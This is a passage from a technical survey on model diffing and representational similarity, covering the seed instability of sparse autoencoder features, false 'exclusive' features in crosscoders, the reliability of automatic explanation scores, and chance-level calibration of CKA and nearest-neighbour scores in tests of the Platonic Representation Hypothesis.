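A feature that fails this test is called an orphan. Some orphans are easy to misread because they have clear meanings. In two SAEs trained on the same model, a feature in one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words. If the SAEs had come from two different models, a researcher might have reported that only one model has a concept of court citations.

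Cosine matching also requires the two SAEs to use the same activation space. Two SAEs trained on one model meet this requirement, and SAEs trained on a base model and its fine-tuned version roughly meet it. Two models trained separately from scratch have no common coordinates, and their activation vectors may have different numbers of dimensions.

### One model, different SAE seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. The two training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The resulting SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

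These percentages are a noise floor like the one for attributions. If two SAEs on the same Llama model share 30% of their features, an overlap of 28% between SAEs on the base and fine-tuned models is almost no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. The researcher would still have more than 90,000 unmatched features, and some would probably look like interesting differences between the models.

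The noise floor depends heavily on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and more overlap with longer training. They also suspect that a shared seed explains another group's success in matching features between layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. A fair noise floor therefore requires SAEs trained from different seeds, both within each model and between the two models.

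In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that matched across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left most of the dictionary's features dead. With 40 active features per input, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with a smaller dictionary and no penalty would learn similar features.

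### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that this instability is less damaging than it looks. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature in one SAE, the probability that another SAE contains a similar one:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at similarity} \ge 0.7}{95}$$

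Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. This is much higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but the two figures aren't comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and a dictionary of 16,384 features, and didn't require the encoder directions to match.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

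| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

An L1 penalty discourages large total activation. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, BatchTopK does the same on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The L1 version was the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With longer training, the share of unstable TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

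To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable features and measured the damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable features still did far more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic explanations for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable features.

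#### Different features, same subspace

Their second argument is that the unstable features of different SAEs fill the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with features along the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses

$$\tfrac13(1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,1,-2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-2,1).$$

These three directions are also at right angles and span the same space. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 2/3 with any feature in the other, so all six are orphans at a threshold of 0.7.

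Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features have an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is still a large region, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of features. Better evidence is that the main directions of one seed's unstable features capture another seed's unstable features almost as well as that seed's own main directions do. In a simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, features confined to a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. They acknowledge that this shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

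Before claiming that model B lacks one of model A's features, a researcher can use the same idea to check whether a small group of B's features spans that feature's direction. The group has to be small because a full dictionary spans practically the whole activation space and would pass the check for any feature.

#### Important features that don't reappear

In some models, the features that most affect predictions are mostly unstable, contrary to the argument that stable features carry most of the signal. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. For 50 features chosen at random, the average was 19 to 27.

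They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions that put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct a value of 10 along that direction with one feature, or with two features at 60 degrees to either side of it:

$$10\,(0.5,\ 0.87) + 10\,(0.5,\ -0.87) = (10,\ 0)$$

Two features can add up to the right reconstruction when their sideways parts cancel. If a researcher removes one of them, the reconstruction is off by 8.7 in the sideways direction, so the feature looks very important. Another seed can reach the same total with different pairs. TopK doesn't penalise this as long as the features fit within the limit, but an L1 penalty does, because the two features have a total activation of 20, compared with 10 for a single feature. Adding a small L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%.

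Both findings can be true because the features responsible make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so the random groups that Gerasimov and colleagues removed would have contained few of them. But researchers usually start with the most important features, and in these models the top 50 from two SAEs would hardly match even if both SAEs came from the same model. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised sharing among the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the ordinary instability remains.

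#### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested for this in two image models. Li removed one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from the activations, separately removed its partner feature, which came from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

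Many of the failures were probably poor matches to begin with, because Li paired every feature and set no minimum similarity. But the usual minimum wouldn't have been enough. At the layer where the features act, the squared difference between what they contribute, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the activations over all inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their sizes. Passing requires 0.25 or less. With $c = 0.7$, the lowest possible value is 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same inputs. The test itself uses the model's output, but a rule based on this formula predicted the result correctly for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer in each setting. A similarity of 0.7 can show that two features are related, but two features that similar are not interchangeable.

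### Crosscoders and false exclusives

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation $f_j$ for an input but a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's direction for the base model has almost zero length, the feature contributes almost nothing to the crosscoder's reconstruction of that model's activations. Researchers took this to mean that the feature represents a concept that exists only in the chat model.

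Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this interpretation on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They compared the lengths of the two directions with

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\bigr)}\right)$$

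A value of 0.5 means that the base and chat directions are equally long. Features above 0.9 were labelled "chat-only"; their base direction is less than a fifth as long as their chat direction. A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 such features, and most turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

The cause is the L1 penalty, which adds $\mu f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the training loss for each feature. It can produce false exclusives in two ways.

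Minder and colleagues call the first one complete shrinkage. As a simplified example, suppose a concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and its activation is 1. For each model, training sets the crosscoder's length $b$ to minimise $(a-b)^2 + 0.8b$, where $a$ is the true strength. The minimum is at $b = a - 0.4$, or at zero if that is negative, so the chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets 0. The true strengths would give $\Delta = 0.8$, but the crosscoder's lengths give $\Delta = 1$, the value for a feature found only in the chat model.

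In the other, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only feature. If the activation is 5 and both directions have length 1, the penalties, leaving out the constant $\mu$, are:

| | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 5 × (1 + 1) | 10 |
| Two exclusive features | 5 × (1 + 0) + 5 × (0 + 1) | 10 |

The reconstructions are identical too, so nothing in the loss favours the shared feature.

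To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, to check for shrinkage, and for the part it reconstructs, to check for decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these checks.

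They fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which does not directly penalize the lengths. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so one shared feature uses less of the limit than two exclusive ones. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the checks, including features for refusals and for false statements by the user. Some may still not be new concepts, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model applies to different inputs.

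BatchTopK has the opposite bias, since it can miss features that really are exclusive to one model. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it will take priority over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a related post, suggests training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. This method recovered 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Subtracting activations makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models with unrelated activation spaces.

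### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias towards shared features with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. A feature reserved for A can't be used to reconstruct B, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

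This also means that a feature's place in a reserved section is not evidence that it is exclusive to one model. A crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model would probably still fill its reserved sections. In simulations with known concepts, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken think safety audits should accept the extra false positives, because missing a difference is worse than investigating a false lead.

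Their main comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Among the Qwen features was one for alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and among the Llama features was one for American exceptionalism. They checked such features outside the crosscoder:

1. Train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's direction into the other model.
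3. Steer each model by adding its version of the direction to the activations, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score.

Both political features scored the maximum of 5. Across samples of features, the dedicated sections had more scores of 5 than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder. A high score is still ambiguous, because a poor translation produces the same score as a missing feature, so it needs to be compared with the scores of shared features under the same map.

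They also retrained the crosscoder with two more seeds and with two smaller reserved sections. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. The Communist Party feature in Qwen is therefore unlikely to be an accident of crosscoder training, though all five runs compared the same two language models. In a second comparison, they found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it isn't an independent case.

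According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, most features in the reserved sections don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They also limit their claim to representations. Llama may well have the concept of Communist Party alignment without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

### When the cut-off for "exclusive" moves

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its specialised subnetworks, with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. They trained one small model of each kind from scratch on the same data.

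A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had near-zero similarity. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it overestimates what the models share, but we would expect near-zero similarity even for shared concepts, because models trained separately have no reason to represent the same concept in the same direction. Some features pointed in exactly opposite directions, which is harder to explain. Chaudhari and colleagues then forced some features to use one direction for both models, which guarantees a similarity of 1. This worked only after they raised the penalty on these shared features from the usual 10–20% of the penalty on the other features to about 70%.

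Minder and colleagues found separate peaks for base-only, shared and chat-only features in Gemma. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear peaks when they compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model, and they set the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. They classified 910 features as specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 18,940 as shared. With the new cut-offs, a "dense-only" feature can have a direction in the mixture-of-experts model up to 60% as long as its direction in the dense model, compared with 20% under the old ones.

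Without a gap between the groups, the counts depend on where the researcher draws the line. They also depend on the scale of each model's activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as large and the researcher didn't rescale them, a concept that mattered equally in both models would get a value of 0.71 and count as dense-only. Minder and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution towards "chat-only".

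The conclusion that mixture-of-experts models learn fewer unique features therefore needs at least two more checks. One is to report the counts at several cut-offs after rescaling. The other is to train a crosscoder on two dense models that differ only in their random seed. If this crosscoder also found thousands of "exclusive" features, or a split as uneven as 3,226 to 910, the result could be explained without the difference in architecture.

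### Scores for automatic explanations

Dictionaries contain too many features for people to inspect one by one, so researchers have a language model describe each feature from examples that activate it. A second language model then scores the description by using it to predict where the feature is active. Jiralerspong and Bricken used such descriptions to choose which exclusive features to investigate.

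van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on arbitrary choices in this process. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

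A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the process changes. A value of 0 means that a feature's score under one condition doesn't help to predict its score under another. They report these values for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

| What changes | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
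| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Simulation scores how well the second model predicts a feature's activation on each token, and detection scores how well it picks out the texts that activate the feature. For both methods, when different examples were drawn from the same collection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would produce.

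Across all four scoring methods, these choices accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Some of the effect of the text collection may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that doesn't justify differences between draws from the same collection.

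Averages over many features are more reliable than individual scores. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. When only the SAE type changed, two types differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, or about five standard errors with some 250 features each, but by only 0.01 on another score. Comparing two models' average scores can therefore be meaningful if both models go through the same process, although the result may depend on the scoring method. Scores from different papers are much harder to compare.

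Even a reliably high score doesn't show that the model learned the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of their features still had high detection scores, although few reappeared across seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites similar work in which random features scored as well as trained ones. Before claiming that only one model has a concept, a researcher should at least check that the feature reappears with other SAE or crosscoder seeds and that its description still holds for a new sample of examples.

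## Comparing whole representations with similarity scores

A similarity score is computed directly from two models' activations on the same inputs, so it doesn't require training a second network or choosing a matching rule, as comparing the models feature by feature does. But the score means little without a baseline from unrelated models, and for some scores that baseline is surprisingly high.

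### Two scores on the same six inputs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares overall geometry. Put one model's activations in a table $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other model to get $Y$. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

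where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries. The top is large when neurons in one model vary together with neurons in the other. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) compares only who is near whom. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in each model, then

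$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose three models each turn an input into a single number (all invented):

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| **Model B** | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 | −1 | 1 |
| **Model C** | −12 | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Models A and B have the same three pairs but in a different order. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k=1$ is 1, but CKA, which for single numbers is the squared correlation, is only 0.26. Model C has A's order with different gaps, so the dog is closer to the car than to the cat. Its CKA with A is 0.91, but only two of the six inputs keep their nearest neighbour, so mKNN is 0.33.

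If we shuffled which input goes with which row of B, both scores would average 1/5, so a CKA of 0.26 is barely above chance.

### Wider models look more alike

The two chance levels agree in this example only because each model has one neuron. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that they come apart as models get wider. Take two models with $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons whose activations have nothing to do with each other, and let every neuron have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the rest. The true covariances between the models are all zero. Covariances estimated from $n$ inputs are not, and each has an average square of $1/(n-1)$. Adding them up over all pairs of neurons gives an expected total of

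$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 inputs and widths of 768 and 4,096, the total is about 3,075. CKA divides it by totals from within each model, which also grow with width, but not fast enough to cancel the effect. For normally distributed activations, the chance level works out to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{n+d_x}\cdot\frac{d_y}{n+d_y}}$$

which is 0.59 here, for two models with nothing in common.

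Width hardly matters for mKNN. By chance, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the other, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

The inflation doesn't go away when the models really are related. The third column below is for two models that share enough signal to have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs:

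| Width of both models | CKA if unrelated | CKA if the true value is 0.25 | mKNN if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The amount of shared signal is the same in the first and last rows, but a researcher comparing them might conclude that large models agree far more than small ones.

Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average of CKA over all shuffles of the inputs as $\sqrt{p_x p_y}/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions the activations spread over. With about 1,000 inputs, two models that are 4,096 neurons wide but have an effective dimension of 20 have a chance level of only 0.02. Width therefore raises the chance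 level only to the extent that it raises the effective dimension. Among the real vision models that Gröger and colleagues tested, the correction did increase with width (a correlation of 0.88).

Debiased versions of CKA average zero for unrelated models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also stays near zero for them. It ranks the pairwise distances in each model and correlates the two rankings.

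### Deeper models get more chances

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of the other, so many compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers there are $M = L_A L_B$ pairs, and the highest of many chance scores is above average. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and their upper tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

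$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs. If the scores were independent and normal, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs, and the best would be about 3.5 standard deviations above it. Sixteen times as many comparisons add less than one standard deviation, so the inflation grows slowly, but it always favours the deeper models.

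The formula gives an upper limit, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and a real search therefore has fewer effective comparisons than $M$. Real layers also differ in their chance levels, and the search tends to select those with the highest chance scores. This makes it hard to correct for depth with a formula.

### Shuffling with the search repeated

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by running the whole analysis on shuffled data:

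1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one input line up with the other model's activations for a different input. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and record the new highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. Pool $T$ with the shuffled maxima and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of them exceed.

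The calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

and the p-value comes from the add-one formula. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that shuffled data could easily produce scores 0.

Step 3 is essential because, in simulations with unrelated layers, correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score still gave results that rose with depth. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled search has the same effective number of comparisons as the real one. Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of one scene, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups.

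Calibration can change which pair of models looks more alike. Suppose two small models have a best CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.60, while two large models have a best CKA of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.76. The calibrated scores are 0.25 for the small models and 0.17 for the large ones, so the small models are rated more similar after calibration.

### Do models converge as they scale?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the capability of the language model. But larger language models also tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth raise similarity scores even between unrelated models.

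Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibration. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to 17 vision models and the captions to 12 language models, and took the best layer pair for each of the 204 combinations. These are the correlations between the score and the language model's capability:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
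| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence in global geometry largely disappears while convergence in neighbourhoods remains, and they propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to neighbourhoods. When they restricted CKA to very short distances, the calibrated scores fell to about zero. The models apparently place the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs differ from model to model.

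Only the trend "largely disappears." All 204 combinations were still significantly more similar than shuffled data, on both global and local scores. The correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, though it is a rough estimate because the 204 combinations involve only 12 language models.

#### Which structure converges

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once, since mKNN is local and ignores distances while CKA is global and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate the two with a global score that ignores distances. For each model they find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and count the share of links that two trees have in common.

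In the six-input example, each tree links the inputs in order. A and C have the same order, so their trees share all five links, although most inputs have different nearest neighbours in A and C. The trees for A and B share three of the five links: cat–dog, car–truck and apple–pear.

On the same 204 combinations, calibrated tree overlap rose with model size much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as its (rescaled) lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$ in the two models diverge:

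$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

In this formula, $\tau$ sets the tolerance. At $\tau = 0.1$, a link whose length differs by 10% gets a weight of 0.39, and the average scores fell to 39% of their unweighted value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At $\tau = 0.01$, both fell to about 6%. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, but the rise with model size also flattened, both locally and globally, which is more telling. This suggests that the models converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, but much less on the distances between them.

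The evidence for the global half is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly repeats mKNN with $k=1$. The three links that A and B share are the nearest-neighbour links. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared links in 136 vision–language combinations. They also make up about 85% of each tree, so a random selection of links would give a similar percentage. The remaining links, which join one cluster to another, overlapped more than chance in nearly every combination, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this overlap grows with model size.

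#### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues also question the result for CKA. Suppose a model has one layer with a chance level of 0.10 and a real score of 0.65, and another with a chance level of 0.60 and a real score of 0.62. The search returns 0.65, but the second layer raises the threshold to at least about 0.60, so the calibrated score is at most about 0.13. Calibrating the first layer alone would give about 0.61. If larger models have layers with a higher effective dimension, the threshold can rise faster than the score and cancel a real trend.

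They measured the rank correlation between language-model size and the best CKA in four families:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the score rose faster than the threshold. When the layer was fixed in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

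Neighbourhood agreement also depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues' protocol clips extreme activations before computing any score. With clipping, mKNN at mid-depth rose with model size across the BLOOMZ models (rank correlation 0.84). When Shi and colleagues only normalised the length of each activation vector, mKNN fell with size (−0.92).

#### How local the neighbourhoods are

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, so overlap between two models' neighbours may only mean that both models put cars near cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept $k=10$ and enlarged the pool of candidates to 15 million. Overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger pool, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Overlap was stable when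 $k$ grew with the pool and stayed at 1% of it.

Some drop is unsurprising, since matching ten neighbours is a stricter test in a larger pool, but overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. Shi and colleagues tested pools of up to 16,384 images and captions and included pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Overlap between the Pythia pairs hardly changed with pool size, while the median for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

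The trend with capability also depends on the pool. With a million candidates and $k=10$, stronger language models were no longer clearly closer to the vision model, but they were when $k$ was 1% of the pool. Language models newer than those in the original study didn't continue the trend on reasoning benchmarks, even with 1,024 inputs.

### "Not unrelated" is a low bar

Shuffling the inputs tests only whether two representations are unrelated. That null hypothesis was rejected for all 204 vision–language combinations, but as with probes, rejecting it doesn't show whether two recipes differ. A calibrated score well below 1 doesn't show that they differ either, because two runs of the same recipe may score no higher.

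Suppose models from recipes A and B have a CKA of 0.62 and the shuffled threshold is 0.30. If two runs of recipe A score 0.64 and two runs of recipe B score 0.60, there is no sign that the recipe matters. If runs of the same recipe score 0.85 instead, that suggests the recipe does matter, even though the shuffled threshold is unchanged. To test the difference, the researcher can use 1 minus the similarity as the distance in the seed-label permutation test. *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings* (2023) has the kind of design this test needs, with six differently initialised networks for each of eight combinations of architecture and learning objective.

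Variation between seeds can be large. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) compares representations of neural data across subjects and attributes 57% to 69% of the variance in its representational measures to the training seed.

One reason is that training often leaves the geometry partly undetermined. Tripling one neuron's activation and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves the network's output unchanged, but in a layer of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, it lowers CKA from 1 to 0.78. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, many times with one recipe. Without regularisation, none of 48 pairs of runs had a CKA within 0.01 of perfect agreement, however much data they used. With weight decay, a form of regularisation that also fixes the scale, runs agreed reliably with at least 4,096 training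 examples. Results for real image classifiers were less clear-cut, but the within-recipe score evidently depends on training details, so it has to be measured for each recipe.

The same example shows why a low CKA is weak evidence that two models behave differently. The ReSi benchmark tests similarity scores for this weakness, using models that differ only in their seed. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes the test as checking whether pairs with more similar representations also make more similar predictions.

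The gap between within-recipe and between-recipe scores can narrow without the recipes agreeing more. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, training that pushed subjects' representations together narrowed the gap between their agreement and its ceiling by 0.057. Agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the ceiling fell further.

A difference in width can also produce a gap between recipes. With 1,024 inputs, the chance CKA between unrelated models is about 0.80 if both are 4,096 neurons wide, 0.11 if both are 128 wide, and 0.30 for one of each. Comparing a wide recipe with a narrow one therefore gives an average chance CKA of 0.46 within recipes and 0.30 between them, so a permutation test on raw CKA could distinguish the recipes even if all the networks were unrelated. Debiased CKA and mKNN avoid this because their chance level is the same within and between recipes.

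## Checking that the models work differently

A permutation test can rule out chance as the source of a difference between explanations, but the models may still not reason differently. CKA, for example, also depends on the width of the models, and attributions can depend on how confident the models are.

Suppose a credit model starts from even odds for a baseline applicant, then adds 2 to the log-odds of approval for an applicant's income and 1 for their savings. A second model adds 4 and 2. It gives every applicant the same label as the first model, but with more confidence. If a researcher computes Shapley values for the predicted probability, income gets 67% of the credit in the first model and 60% in the second. If a recipe always produces overconfident models, this shift would appear in every run, so the test would correctly reject the null hypothesis. But both models weigh income and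 savings in the same ratio. If the researcher instead explains the log-odds and divides each score by the total, income gets 67% in both models.

Rescaling can also remove useful information. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of a similarity measure that differ only in whether they first rescale each model's activations to a common size. The version with rescaling tracked differences in the models' outputs much better for one set of graph networks, but the version without it was better at distinguishing BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels.

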